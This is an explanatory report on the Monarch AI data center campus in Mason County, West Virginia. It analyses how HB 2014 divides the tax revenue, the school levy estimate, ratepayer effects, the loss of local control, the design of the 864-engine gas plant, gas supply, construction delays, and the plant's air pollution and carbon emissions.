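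This is less generous by regional standards than it sounds. Muchow (2026), an analyst for the state treasurer, notes in *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* that Ohio and Pennsylvania don't tax such equipment at all. Virginia taxes it on 60% of its value at first, falling to 5% in the sixth year.

The tax itself has two main parts. Elected officials set the regular levy each year, while an excess levy is an extra rate that local voters approve, usually for schools. HB 2014 changes only where the regular levy goes, and only for the increase in property value that a data center brings. The state divides that money as follows:

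| Recipient | Share of the regular levy on new data center property |
|---|---|
| State fund for cutting the personal income tax | 50% |
| Commission of the host county | 30% |
| All 55 county commissions, by population | 10% |
| Economic grant fund | 5% |
| Electric grid stabilization fund | 5% |

The list does not include school boards, which on average receive 58.7% of the regular levy in rural areas, compared with 40.5% for county commissions. The host county's schools therefore lose their entire usual share, and its commission loses about a quarter of its own. The schools' net loss is smaller, because West Virginia reduces state aid to a school district as its regular levy revenue grows.

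Both sides tend to apply these percentages to the wrong total. In E&E News' *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan*, Morrisey says half of the sector's tax revenue will go toward cutting income taxes. Coyne wrote that the law diverts 70% of the revenue from the host county to the state. Each figure is right for the regular levy but wrong for the whole tax bill where voters have approved excess or bond levies, because revenue from those levies stays in the county.

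The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *HB 2014 fact sheet* (2025) objects that the state constitution requires local property taxes to fund local schools and services. It also argues that the law redistributes local money to the state's wealthiest households, who gain most from an income tax cut. No court is known to have ruled on the constitutional argument as of early December 2026. The West Virginia Legislature's *Special Rules for Tax Distribution of High Impact Data Centers* still contained the formula in July 2026 and required the State Auditor to keep a separate account for each project.

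### The estimate of $90 million a year for schools

In October 2026, about three weeks before a local vote on renewing the school excess levy, State Treasurer Larry Pack published an estimate that data centers would bring Mason County's schools another $90 million a year. Jenkins (2026) reported in *Mason County Schools excess levy election now has annual $90 million consequence* that the money depended on the levy. Voters renewed it on November 3.

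The estimate covers Monarch and a second planned campus, Project Tamarack, about 20 miles north. Starwood Digital Ventures, part of the Florida real estate group Starwood Capital, plans to invest $12 billion in Tamarack. For scale, the school board in neighboring Putnam County budgeted for $54.9 million from all its property taxes in fiscal 2027.

The West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution* makes it possible to work back from the $90 million to the full tax bill. In Mason County, 38.8% of a data center's property tax goes to school excess and bond levies, 3.8% to the county's own, and 57.4% into the state formula. If $90 million is 38.8%, the two campuses would pay about $232 million a year in total:

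| Recipient | Share of total | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County schools | 38.8% | $90 million |
| State income tax fund | 28.7% | $67 million |
| Mason County Commission, from the state formula | 17.2% | $40 million |
| All 55 county commissions | 5.7% | $13 million |
| Mason County government, excess and bond levies | 3.8% | $9 million |
| Economic grant fund | 2.9% | $7 million |
| Electric grid fund | 2.9% | $7 million |

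About 60% would stay in Mason County, close to the 62% and 63% that Muchow calculated for projects in Berkeley and Putnam counties. Without the school levy, the campuses would pay less tax overall, and the local share would fall to roughly a third. The $67 million for income tax cuts would replace only about 3% of the roughly $2 billion West Virginia collects from that tax each year, even though it would come from two of the largest projects in the state.

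The $90 million estimate assumes that both developers finish what they have announced and that voters keep renewing the levy at about the current rate. Muchow's August analysis treated the Berkeley and Putnam projects as fully in place, and the Mason figure presumably works the same way. A school board with that much new revenue might well ask voters for a lower rate. The commentary *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026) notes that the estimate leaves out any later phases, which could raise the total.

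The most important assumption is how much of the investment counts as equipment. The state puts Monarch at $69.2 billion, according to Schulz (2026) in *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*, so the two campuses come to about $81 billion. With a total tax rate of around 2.4%, similar to the rate in Berkeley County, the appraised value behind the estimate would be:

$232 million ÷ 2.4% ÷ 60% ≈ $16 billion

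That is a fifth of the $81 billion, and different mixes of property could produce that total. If land and buildings made up about 15% of the cost at each campus, Monarch would pay around 85% of the tax. But if Tamarack's $12 billion were all land and buildings and Monarch were all equipment, the total would be nearly the same and Tamarack would pay more than three quarters of the tax. The second case is extreme, since Monarch will have buildings too. Still, $12 billion is too little to fill a campus of Tamarack's size with AI chips, so Starwood is probably counting mostly buildings and electrical systems. Mason County's schools could depend on Tamarack much more than the attention given to Monarch suggests.

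Tenney, a local official quoted by WV MetroNews (2025), expected much less revenue from data centers, estimating that a $5 billion project would yield $2 million to $3 million for a county commission and $3 million to $4 million for schools. Scaled up to $81 billion, that is a total of $80 million to $115 million a year, at most half of the $232 million. The gap would make sense if Tenney assumed that nearly everything would qualify for the 5% valuation. Assessors haven't yet had to decide what qualifies at a site like Monarch, where they will also have to decide how to value a very large private power plant. Matt Irby, the state tax commissioner, told lawmakers in May that it would be years before the state could formally assess a large data center, as Schulz reported. Until then, $90 million is a reasonable projection for two finished campuses, but it is too uncertain to base a school budget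 on.

### Whether ratepayers are protected

AIPCorp promised that Monarch would protect ordinary utility customers from higher costs. The promise is strongest for the costs a grid connection would create. A campus with no connection doesn't need new public power lines or substations, or 2 GW of generation from the utility. It also stays out of the regional market in which utilities pay power plants to be available when demand is high. More demand in that market tends to raise the price for everyone. If Nscale abandoned the campus, utility customers wouldn't be left paying for equipment built to serve it. HB 2014 also prohibits charging regulated customers for any cost of a microgrid's generation, transmission or distribution.

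Even off the grid, the campus would still be tied to the gas market. If the first phase ran at an average of 1.7 GW, enough for 1.35 GW of compute plus cooling and other losses, typical gas engines would burn around 0.35 billion cubic feet a day, or about 4% of the roughly 9 billion that West Virginia produces. An 8 GW campus run the same way would need about 1.3 billion, or 14%. The wider Appalachian region produces around four times as much gas as West Virginia, so Monarch's first phase should have little effect on regional prices. The full campus, along with other gas-fired data centers, could raise them noticeably. West Virginians would then pay more for heating and, less directly, for electricity, because gas plants often set wholesale power prices even though the state's own plants mostly burn coal.

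Hope Gas, the utility planning the Prosperity Line pipeline, has household customers who might also have to pay for some of it, depending on the utility's contracts and regulators. The state's summary of the cost rule covers only a microgrid's electrical facilities, and AIPCorp's promise was only about electricity costs.

Nscale could also connect the campus to the grid later. The law would let it sell up to 10% of its output, or about 216 MW for the first phase at full power and 800 MW for the whole 8 GW. Exports alone would probably help ratepayers slightly by adding supply, and the developer would have to pay for its own transmission equipment. The greater concern is that a line built for exports can also carry power in. If Nscale began to rely on the grid as backup, a utility would have to keep plants and lines ready for a very large customer that rarely used them. Ratepayers' protection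 would then depend on what Nscale paid for that service.

The argument for Monarch doesn't extend to everything that HB 2014 encourages. Monarch's promise to ratepayers is much more credible than Tamarack's, because Tamarack would take 2.16 GW from the existing grid. (Monarch's first phase has the same figure, but there it is the capacity of the power plant.) West Virginia's power plants have about 16 GW of capacity but produce a little over 6 GW on average, so Tamarack running at full power would use about a third of their output. Morrisey said that Tamarack wouldn't raise rates because Starwood would pay for all the necessary infrastructure. That covers lines and substations, but not the effect of so much new demand on regional power prices. The law's ban on shifting microgrid costs to the public doesn't apply to Tamarack, which has no microgrid.

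### Local control and the state's reply

HB 2014 also prevents counties and cities from applying their own rules to these projects, including, according to Coyne, noise ordinances, zoning and public health policies. A county commission can still speak to the developer, and residents can comment on state environmental permits, but local officials can't refuse a site or set conditions on it.

In 2025, a resident of Tucker County, in the eastern mountains, came across a notice about a proposed power project and sent a photograph of it to almost four dozen people, none of whom had heard of the project (Insurance Journal, 2025). By the time residents organized, the Legislature had removed most of the community's power over the project. In Mason County, residents formed Mason United to oppose Monarch. Their complaints include flooding near the construction site. People in the surrounding communities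 feel ignored, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked*.

The case for limiting local control is that a developer about to commit billions of dollars wants assurance that a new county commission won't change the rules halfway through, and that local opposition can stop a project that benefits the whole state. Anthony Balestieri, Starwood Digital Ventures' chief executive, said the law and the environment it created had drawn the company to West Virginia. The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy argues that places without local rules attract the worst developers, and that the law could damage other industries such as tourism. Neither side has much evidence yet, because no large data center has operated under the law. The secrecy is harder to defend than the limits on zoning. Protecting a company's prices and customer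 names is normal, but residents need information about a project even more when they can't regulate it.

The state has mostly responded by emphasizing money and jobs. Morrisey's plan of September 2026 calls for reducing the harm data centers cause and sharing their benefits with residents and local governments. Nick Preservati, director of the state's Office of Energy, argues that better jobs and a stronger economy would also improve health in a state with high rates of heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses. Conduit Street's *WV Builds Data Center Strategy Around Growth and Local Revenue* (2026) reports that state leaders say their broader push has generated about $96 billion in private investment and more than 19,000 projected jobs. If that total includes Monarch's $69.2 billion, the unfinished campus accounts for more than 70% of the investment.

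Tax revenue is a stronger argument for the project than jobs. In April 2026, Daniel Shapiro expected 700 people to work at Monarch's first phase (Ross, 2026, *Construction 'weeks away,' Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). That would matter in a small county, but it is very few jobs for the amount invested. In August, Nscale published a report on the economic and tax effects that it had commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The tax money could transform Mason County's schools if both campuses are built. But it doesn't restore residents' say over the project, and the closest they came to a local vote on data centers in 2026 was the school levy.

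## The gas power plant and its construction

The tax revenue and jobs that West Virginia expects from Monarch depend on a power plant that Nscale has not yet built. The April 2026 application describes 864 gas engines with a total generating capacity of 2.16 GW, about the same as a large coal-fired station. Nscale aims to reach 2 GW by the first half of 2028 and about 8 GW in 2031. By early December 2026 it had cleared and graded land, but there was no public sign that it had installed any engines.

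### From the pipeline to the chips

The gas would come from wells in the Marcellus and Utica shales and reach the area through long-distance pipelines. The Information reported in March that Nscale planned to tap two nearby pipelines, but did not name them. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, published in the newsletter measuredai, identifies the most likely source as Mountaineer XPress, a 36-inch line and the only high-capacity interstate pipeline that crosses both Mason County and neighboring Putnam County. The gas would arrive at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), which also fits this inference because that pressure is typical of a long-distance pipeline and far above the pressure in a local utility's mains. The inference is sensible, but no company has confirmed it.

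The Prosperity Line would run the last 30 miles, north from Putnam County along W.Va. 62, the Ohio River and a CSX railroad. Hope Gas plans to invest $250 million in the line and operate it. Monarch is the main reason for building it, but Hope Gas also expects to serve homes, small businesses, the manufacturer Felman Alloys and projects planned by Babcock & Wilcox. The company announced a 24-inch pipe, but the state permit application covers both 24-inch and 30-inch pipe. According to measuredai, pairing a larger trunk line with a smaller delivery line is routine. Nscale and Hope Gas may also be leaving room for later phases.

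At the plant, three stations would lower the gas pressure to less than 150 psi. Gas can cool by 70°F or more when its pressure falls that far, enough to ice up valves, so six heaters would warm it first. Each engine burns the gas in 20 cylinders and produces 3,513 horsepower. Its generator converts about 95% of that power into electricity, or 2.5 MW.

Nscale would group the engines into 12 power nodes. Each node would have 72 engines, in eight halls of nine, and would supply one wing of a data center building through switchgear, the heavy breakers and switches that connect and isolate circuits. The three data center buildings would be H-shaped, with four wings each, and Ross reports that one building would stand on the runway of the former Mason County Airport. Each wing would need up to 150 MW. Most of that would go to racks of Nvidia chips, at about 200 kW per rack, and much of the rest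 would go to cooling.

The campus would have very little protection against losing its gas. The application includes 48 large diesel generators and 12 smaller ones. At typical ratings of 4 MW and 1 MW, they add up to around 200 MW, or 11% of the site's peak demand. That should keep pumps, controls and some of the cooling running while operators shut the computers down safely, but it can't keep the computers working. Two supply pipelines would help if one failed, though if both fed the Prosperity Line, a break anywhere in those last 30 miles would still stop the campus.

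### Small engines instead of large turbines

Developers of large gas plants usually buy a few turbines of several hundred megawatts each. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust from those turbines also makes steam to drive another turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same gas. Nscale chose engines mainly because this equipment had years-long waiting lists. The Caterpillar generator sets were "small and fast to deploy", Stu Pann, a senior adviser at Nscale, told The Information.

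The engines need roughly 8,500 British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 6,500 for a good combined-cycle plant. At 2 GW and a gas price of $3 per million Btu, the extra fuel would cost Nscale about $100 million a year. That would be a large expense for a power company, but it is small compared with the value of the AI chips. If $50 billion of chips last four years, they lose about $34 million of value a day, so starting up three days sooner would cover a year of the extra fuel, provided the chips would otherwise have sat idle. On these numbers, Nscale was right to choose the engines, at least for the first phase.

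Small units also suit a site without backup from the grid. If a 500 MW turbine failed, the campus would lose more than a quarter of its peak supply at once, and Nscale would need another turbine standing by to replace it. The failure of one 2.5 MW engine would reduce supply by about 0.14% of the peak.

The third advantage is speed of response. Thousands of chips training one AI model start and stop calculating together, which makes power demand swing by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to measuredai. On a public grid, hundreds of other generators absorb these swings. Monarch's engines would have to absorb them alone, and if demand rose faster than they could follow, they would slow down and the supply frequency would fall. Caterpillar's fast-response generator sets can go from zero to full power in about seven seconds, according to Cleanview. That is fast for a power plant but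 much too slow for changes within a second.

The planned batteries would handle those. The companies haven't said how large the batteries would be, but they need high power more than a large store of energy. Covering the full 1.8 GW peak for seven seconds takes only 3.5 megawatt-hours, whereas covering it for an hour would take 1,800. Batteries sized to cover a few seconds would provide almost no help in a long gas outage.

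Maintenance is the main drawback of using so many engines. Crews must look after the spark plugs, valves and oil of 864 engines, which have 17,280 cylinders in total. If each engine ran nearly all year and stopped for service every 2,000 hours, crews would carry out about ten services a day. They could do most of this work without affecting the computers, because they would shut down only a few engines at a time. But Nscale needs a large, well-organized maintenance operation at a site where it has never run a power plant.

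### How many engines, and how many to spare

Published counts for the plant are roughly 1,000 generators, 984 engines and 864 engines. The generating capacity comes from the 864 engines, which at 2.5 MW each make 2.16 GW. According to Ross, the figure of 984, which Marcellus Drilling News used in a headline in May, also counts 120 units for emergency power, fire pumps and heating the fuel gas. The figure of roughly 1,000 from March may be 984 rounded up, in which case it was wrong to describe them all as gas-powered generators. It could also reflect an earlier design with smaller engines, since 1,000 sets of 2 MW each would make exactly 2 GW.

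The itemized list in measuredai doesn't quite reach 984:

| Equipment | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar G3520K gas engines | 864 | Main power |
| Caterpillar C175-20 diesel engines | 48 | Emergency power |
| Generac diesel units | 12 | Emergency power |
| Clarke diesel engines | 6 | Fire pumps |
| Gas-burning heaters | 6 | Warming the fuel gas |
| Total | 936 | |

The two counts differ by 48, which is also the number of large diesel engines. Either the higher count includes those engines twice or the lower count leaves out a second set of 48. The higher count also includes six heaters, which are not engines, so it should be given as 978 engines and six heaters.

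The January order doesn't fully match the application either. Modern Power Systems' *Caterpillar to supply 2 GW to AIP's Monarch campus* reported an order for the 16-cylinder G3516, whereas the application specifies the 20-cylinder G3520K. In its March release, Nscale (2026) mentioned only the G3500 series, which includes both models. Nscale probably switched to the larger model between January and April. The claimed seven-second start was for the G3516, so it may not apply exactly to the engines Nscale now plans to install. An order of exactly 2 GW would also include only 800 of the larger engines, 64 fewer than the application specifies, but the companies may have rounded the figure.

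At full demand, a wing needs the output of 60 of its node's 72 engines, which leaves 12 spare. The campus therefore has 144 spare engines, which provide 360 MW of capacity above its peak demand of about 1.8 GW. Whether this is enough depends on how reliable the engines are and whether the nodes can share power.

If each engine is out of service 10% of the time, at random, a wing that relied only on its own node would run short of power about 2.5% of the time at full demand, or nine days a year. At least one of the 12 wings would be short about a quarter of the time. If all the nodes shared power, 144 spare engines would be available to cover an average of 86 out of service, and shortages would almost never happen. The design seems to allow some sharing, because the drawings described by measuredai show each node routed toward its neighbors as well as its own building. If engines are out only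 5% of the time, sharing matters little, because even an isolated node would almost never run short. These estimates don't account for a fault that stops many engines together, such as a loss of gas pressure or an error in the control system.

### How much gas the plant would burn

At 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, an engine turns about 40% of the heat in its fuel into electricity. A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds a little over 1,000 Btu, so 2 GW at full power for a day would need:

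2,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 8,500 Btu = 408 billion Btu ≈ 0.4 billion cubic feet

According to measuredai, a plant of about 2 GW would burn 0.3 to 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The top of that range is right for full power, because burning only 0.3 billion would require an efficiency of 53%, which engines of this kind don't reach. Average use would be a little lower, at about 0.35 billion. A plant with four times the capacity would need about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day at full power.

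| | Billion cubic feet a day |
|---|---|
| Monarch at 2 GW, full power | 0.4 |
| Monarch at 8 GW, full power | 1.6 |
| Prosperity Line, 24-inch pipe (estimate) | 0.6 |
| Mountaineer XPress, total capacity | 2.66 |
| Mountaineer XPress, capacity not yet under contract | About 0.05 |

Hope Gas did not give the Prosperity Line's capacity in its announcement. The estimate of 0.6 billion comes from standard gas flow formulas, assuming that the pressure falls from 1,400 to 1,200 psi over the 30 miles. This would supply the first phase and leave about a third of the pipe's capacity for other customers, but it would fall far short of supplying 8 GW. A 30-inch pipe under the same conditions could carry around 1 billion, so even one pipe of each size along the whole route would barely supply 8 GW and would leave nothing for other customers.

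The Mountaineer XPress pipeline is large enough for the first phase, which would take about 15% of its capacity. But customers have already reserved about 98% of that capacity, and the remainder would cover only an eighth of what Monarch needs. Nscale would have to buy gas from a company that has reserved capacity, or pay for an expansion. Buying from such a company is common and should be possible at this scale.

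At 8 GW, Monarch would need 60% of the line, and Nscale probably couldn't get that much without new long-distance capacity. According to S&P Global, the pipeline company TC Energy will spend $1.5 billion to add 0.8 billion cubic feet a day to its Columbia Gas Transmission system. The project is backed by a 20-year agreement with a utility and could later expand to 2 billion cubic feet a day. That capacity is not for Monarch, but if costs rose in proportion, enough new capacity for an 8 GW campus would cost about $3 billion.

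### The 8 GW target

ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction* and many other reports mention 8 GW, but only about a quarter of it has got beyond a plan:

| Stage | Generating capacity |
|---|---|
| Target for 2031 | About 8 GW |
| In the construction application of April 2026 | 2.16 GW |
| Engines ordered in January 2026 | 2 GW |
| Covered by an issued air permit, late November 2026 | None |
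| Reported as installed, early December 2026 | None |

The permit row is based on WVDEP's *NSR Permit Applications*, a list of current applications that still included Monarch in late November. The agency aims to remove permits from its list of open applications soon after issuing them.

Land could be a problem for the 8 GW target. The air permit application covers about 1,100 acres for 2.16 GW of generation and the data centers that would use it. At the same density, 8 GW would need more than 4,000 acres, nearly twice the 2,250 acres that HB 2014 allows in one microgrid district, and the full site would hold only about 4.4 GW. Some of the 1,100 acres may be buffer land or room for expansion, so 8 GW might still fit. But Nscale would need a much denser layout for the later phases, or perhaps large turbines, which produce more power per acre. These could arrive in time if Nscale ordered them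 soon.

Reaching 8 GW with engines alone would take 3,200 of them, 2,336 more than in the first phase. Under the January agreement, Caterpillar is to deliver the first 864 over the 12 months to August 2027, or 72 a month. At that pace, it could deliver the rest by about the middle of 2030. The 2031 target is therefore possible in theory, but Nscale would need to place an order several times the size of the first and secure the permits, gas and customers for the expansion. In April, Daniel Shapiro had no timeline for starting even the second phase, Ross reported.

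Shapiro also told Ross that the full campus would generate 8 GW and use 6.7 GW for computing and AI. The 6.7 GW probably includes cooling. In the first phase, only 1.35 GW of the 2.16 GW generating capacity is for computing, but total peak demand is 1.8 GW, or 83% of capacity. The same share of 8 GW is almost exactly 6.7 GW. By the same proportions, computing alone would be closer to 5 GW.

In March, Nscale said the microgrid was designed for a future grid connection that would let it export electricity. The air permit application, however, covers a plant that has no grid connection and cannot sell power to the local utility.

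Nscale would have only a modest amount of power to sell while the computers were busy. Selling the 216 MW that the law allows from the first phase would use 60% of the spare capacity at peak demand. Nscale could sell more safely when demand was lower, or before it had filled all the buildings with chips. It would also have to join the queue for a grid connection.

### Construction up to December 2026

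The companies have given several schedules for the first phase:

| Date | Source | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AIPCorp | First power in 2026, 2 GW in 2027 |
| March 2026 | Nscale | First computing in late 2027, 2 GW by the first half of 2028 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Shapiro | Construction finished by the end of 2026, about 2 GW early in 2027 |

Shapiro's April schedule for the full 2 GW was the most ambitious, and it could not have been right. At an even pace, Caterpillar would have delivered 288 engines by the end of 2026 and 504 by the end of March 2027, enough for 1.26 GW. Crews also need time to install and test the engines, and HeavyQuip Magazine's *AIP, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT sign deal for 2 GW* (2026) reported that they would be ready within months of delivery. With the last engines due in August 2027, the earliest realistic date for full power was late 2027 or early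 2028. Nscale's March target fits the engine order but leaves only a few months for delays.

In March the state issued a permit for an 80.8-acre pad for part of the power plant, and crews began clearing land in April. Heavy rain on July 11 overwhelmed the site's stormwater controls. WVDEP (2026) then ordered the company to stop disturbing land in a separate drainage area, where it had started work before installing the required sediment controls. Work there could resume only after the agency verified that the site complied with its permit. The order did not close the whole site, and its effect on the schedule is unconfirmed.

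The pipeline was probably late as well. Hope Gas had planned to start building in April and finish by the end of 2026, but the state was still reviewing the construction permit in mid-June, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). measuredai's statement that construction began in April most likely repeats the original plan. If crews started in July and needed the same nine months, they would finish around the end of March 2027. That would be too late for the line to supply gas in 2026 but early enough for computing to begin in late 2027.

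When Cleanview last checked, in about August, Nscale had not begun constructing any data center buildings or generation equipment. On September 20, Jenkins (2026), in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*, quoted the site manager, Jason Bechtle, as saying that civil work was continuing and the company was "nearing the point" of vertical construction. So the buildings, each about 1.7 million square feet, were not yet going up three months before Shapiro's date for finishing construction.

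By November, Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia* described 1.38 GW of first-phase compute capacity as "currently under construction", slightly more than the 1.35 GW in the Microsoft letter. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) also described the data center as under construction. Both descriptions are accurate in that builders were working on the site, but neither establishes how far vertical construction had progressed or that the full 1.38 GW of buildings, engines and chips was partly complete.

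The first engines were due in September, but Nscale and Caterpillar don't appear to have announced any arrivals as of early December. Some may have come without an announcement, or Caterpillar may be holding them until the site is ready. The missing air permit is a bigger concern, because a company can usually clear and grade land without one but can't install the engines. If deliveries are on schedule, each month without a permit adds roughly 72 engines to the backlog.

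Nscale was still hiring in September, but the number of people working on the site is unconfirmed. The company forecasts on its campus page more than 9,400 jobs a year across West Virginia during construction and 4,220 permanent jobs once the first phase is running. The permanent figure is six times the 700 people Shapiro expected to work at the campus, so most of those jobs must be elsewhere, at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. The construction figure probably includes many such jobs too.

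By late August, the expected opening had settled at the end of 2027, the date given in *Aker-selskap bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026). That is about a year later than AIPCorp's original date for first power, but it matches the date Nscale gave in March for the first computing. Nscale doesn't need the whole plant by then because it could open one wing at a time. A single wing needs only one node of 72 engines and would provide about 110 MW of computing. Opening the first wing by the end of 2027 is still achievable if the state issues the air permit early that year. Getting all 12 nodes running by the middle of 2028 is much harder, and Nscale could easily miss that date by a year even if the first wing opens on time.

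## Air pollution, water and local objections

WVDEP, the state's environmental regulator, must issue an air permit before Nscale can install any of Monarch's 864 gas engines. The agency's preliminary review found that the plant can meet air-quality rules but would be a major source of hazardous air pollutants, Meadows reported on December 1, 2026. A plant can do both because the federal rule on these pollutants limits how much each engine may emit but does not limit the number of engines.

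### How the state reviews a gas plant

WVDEP first checks whether an application is complete. It then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit, and the public has 30 days to comment on the draft. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group described these steps to Ross in May and expected the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take part as well.

Reviewers judge a new plant by its potential to emit. Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Power Behind AI*, describe this as an early estimate of a plant's annual emissions if it ran at its maximum allowed capacity with the required pollution controls. They work for the Environmental Integrity Project (EIP), which tracks gas plants planned for data centers. Actual emissions are usually lower because machines stand idle, but some plants exceed their limits. For an existing power plant, regulators can use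 its operating record instead. The State of West Virginia's *45 CSR 14* (2018), the rule for major new sources, uses average emissions over 24 consecutive months. Monarch has no operating record, so all its potential emissions count as new.

The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) can refuse a permit if a plant would break an emission limit or make pollution in the surrounding air exceed a health standard, but not because of local opposition. WVDEP explained the limits of its authority in its *Response to Comments* (2025) on Ridgeline, a gas plant for a data center in Tucker County. It approved Ridgeline five months after the application, while acknowledging that most comments opposed it, according to Government Technology's *Acknowledging Opposition, West Virginia OKs Data Center*. Opponents were still pursuing a second appeal in 2026, according to the Sierra Club's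 *DATA CENTERS IN THE MOUNTAIN STATE* (2026).

The same Sierra Club article criticizes heavily redacted air permits. Monarch's application is fairly open by comparison, since measuredai was able to list every engine type in it.

Monarch's review has already taken longer than Ridgeline's. Nscale's subsidiary applied on April 20, and the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (WVDEP) still listed the application in late November, with no deadline for comments. The preliminary finding is a standard step toward approval. WVDEP's *AIR QUALITY PERMIT NOTICE* for a 117-engine data center plant in Mingo County used similar words to announce that the agency intended to approve the permit. Monarch was therefore probably at or near the draft stage in early December, but there was no sign of a final permit.

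### Formaldehyde and other hazardous pollutants

Federal law lists nearly 190 hazardous air pollutants that can cause cancer or other serious harm. A plant is a major source if it could emit at least 10 short tons (20,000 pounds) a year of any one of them, or 25 short tons of them combined. WVDEP's preliminary review estimates that Monarch could emit about 619 short tons a year, including about 299 of formaldehyde. The total is roughly 25 times the combined threshold, and the formaldehyde alone is roughly 30 times the threshold for a single pollutant.

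Developers often design plants to stay just under these thresholds. The wood-burning plant that a Fidelis subsidiary proposed near Monarch could emit 24.01 tons in total, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Fact Sheet R13-3708*. A South Carolina data center with its own generators and turbines could emit 9.39 tons of formaldehyde and 19.65 tons in total, according to the South Carolina Department of Environmental Services (2026).

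Nscale had no realistic way to do the same with 864 engines. Formaldehyde forms when an engine doesn't burn all its gas, and these engines leave more gas unburned than large turbines do. EPA's standard emission factor for them is 0.0528 pounds of formaldehyde per million Btu of fuel, before any treatment. At that rate, Monarch would release about 4,200 tons a year if it ran continuously at 2.16 GW, and it would have to remove more than 99.7% of that to stay below 10 tons.

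Controls would have to remove about 93% of emissions to bring them down to the 299 tons in the review. An oxidation catalyst, a coated filter in the exhaust that helps the remaining pollutants react with oxygen, can plausibly do that. The South Carolina generators are also due to have these catalysts. The federal rule requires new engines of this kind at a major source either to cut carbon monoxide, which the same catalyst removes, by 93% or to have no more than 14 parts per million of formaldehyde in their exhaust. Monarch's 299 tons works out to about 1.5 parts per million. WVDEP's finding that the plant can comply is therefore believable if the catalysts work as designed.

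Meadows reasonably objects to judging Monarch by its potential emissions before it has run, but adjusting for expected use makes little difference. The first phase would need about 1.7 GW on average, or 79% of the plant's capacity. If the 619 tons assumes that every engine runs all year, average use would lower the total to about 490 tons, still nearly 20 times the threshold. Worn catalysts could raise it again.

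Compliance with the rule is also a poor guide to what the neighbors would breathe. The federal government sets health standards for the outdoor concentration of a few common pollutants, but not for formaldehyde. Nearby exposure depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance to the nearest houses. Engine stacks are usually much shorter than a coal plant's, so a ton of pollution from an engine tends to reach the ground closer to its source and in a higher concentration.

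Much will depend on testing and enforcement after the plant opens. Meadows, who broadly supports the project, wants the state to explain how it will verify compliance. Federal enforcement may not help much. The Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* reports that the Justice Department filed only 16 civil complaints in cases referred by EPA, a record low.

### Nitrogen oxides and fine particles

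Nitrogen oxides and fine particles will probably affect more people than formaldehyde, because they travel farther. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which can worsen asthma. Fine particles can trigger asthma attacks and are linked to heart attacks, strokes and early death.

WVDEP's exact figures for nitrogen oxides and fine particles at Monarch are unconfirmed. The 74 planned data center plants in EIP's data would emit an average of about 310 short tons of nitrogen oxides and 230 of fine particles per gigawatt. At that rate, a plant of Monarch's size would emit roughly 670 tons of nitrogen oxides and 490 of fine particles. These estimates may be too low for Monarch because many of the plants in EIP's data would use turbines.

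The other method starts from the engines' emission rates. Modern gas engines produce around half a gram of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour before treatment, which would come to almost 15,000 tons a year at Monarch. Selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia or a similar chemical into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, typically removes about 90%, leaving about 1,500 tons. EPA's standard emission factor for particles gives about 800 tons a year.

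| Pollutant | Monarch's first phase, short tons a year | Threshold for a major source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde | 299 | 10 | WVDEP review |
| All hazardous pollutants | 619 | 25 | WVDEP review |
| Nitrogen oxides | 700 to 1,500 | 250 | Estimate, with controls |
| Fine particles | 500 to 800 | 250 | Estimate |

The threshold for common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides is 100 tons for certain industries, including power plants with large fossil-fuel steam boilers, and 250 tons for most others. Monarch's engines make no steam, so the 250-ton threshold probably applies, and the plant exceeds it on either estimate. The operator of a major source has to use the best available control technology, which regulators choose case by case, and model how emissions would spread to show that they wouldn't raise local air pollution above the health standards. Selective catalytic reduction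 is the obvious choice for nitrogen oxides, but it is unconfirmed whether Monarch's draft conditions include it.

Bird and colleagues found that air permits for data center power plants rarely cover the data centers' own backup generators, but Monarch's application also covers its emergency diesel engines.

Two coal plants, Gavin and Kyger Creek, stand just across the river from the site in Cheshire, Ohio, with a combined capacity of about 3.7 GW. In 2002, after residents complained about pollution from Gavin, the utility that owned the plant bought most of the village for about $20 million. The modeling for Monarch has to account for existing air pollution, so the combined effect matters more than Monarch's own contribution.

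### Carbon dioxide

The plant's fuel use gives a good estimate of its carbon dioxide, because nearly all the carbon in natural gas leaves the engine in that form. Burning a million Btu of gas produces about 53 kilograms. At 2 GW for a full year:

2,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 8,500 Btu = 149 trillion Btu

149 trillion Btu × 53 kg per million Btu ≈ 7.9 million metric tons

Annual emissions would be about 6.7 million metric tons at an average of 1.7 GW and about 32 million at 8 GW. Combined-cycle turbines producing 2 GW would emit about 6 million metric tons a year, almost 2 million less than the engines chosen for faster deployment.

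Unburned methane from the engines could add the equivalent of another 2.4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Some gas passes through an engine unburned, and oxidation catalysts remove very little of it. At EPA's factor of 1.25 pounds of methane per million Btu of fuel, the engines would emit about 84,000 metric tons of methane a year at 2 GW. Ton for ton, methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. The factor is more than 20 years old, and newer engines may emit less. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the total.

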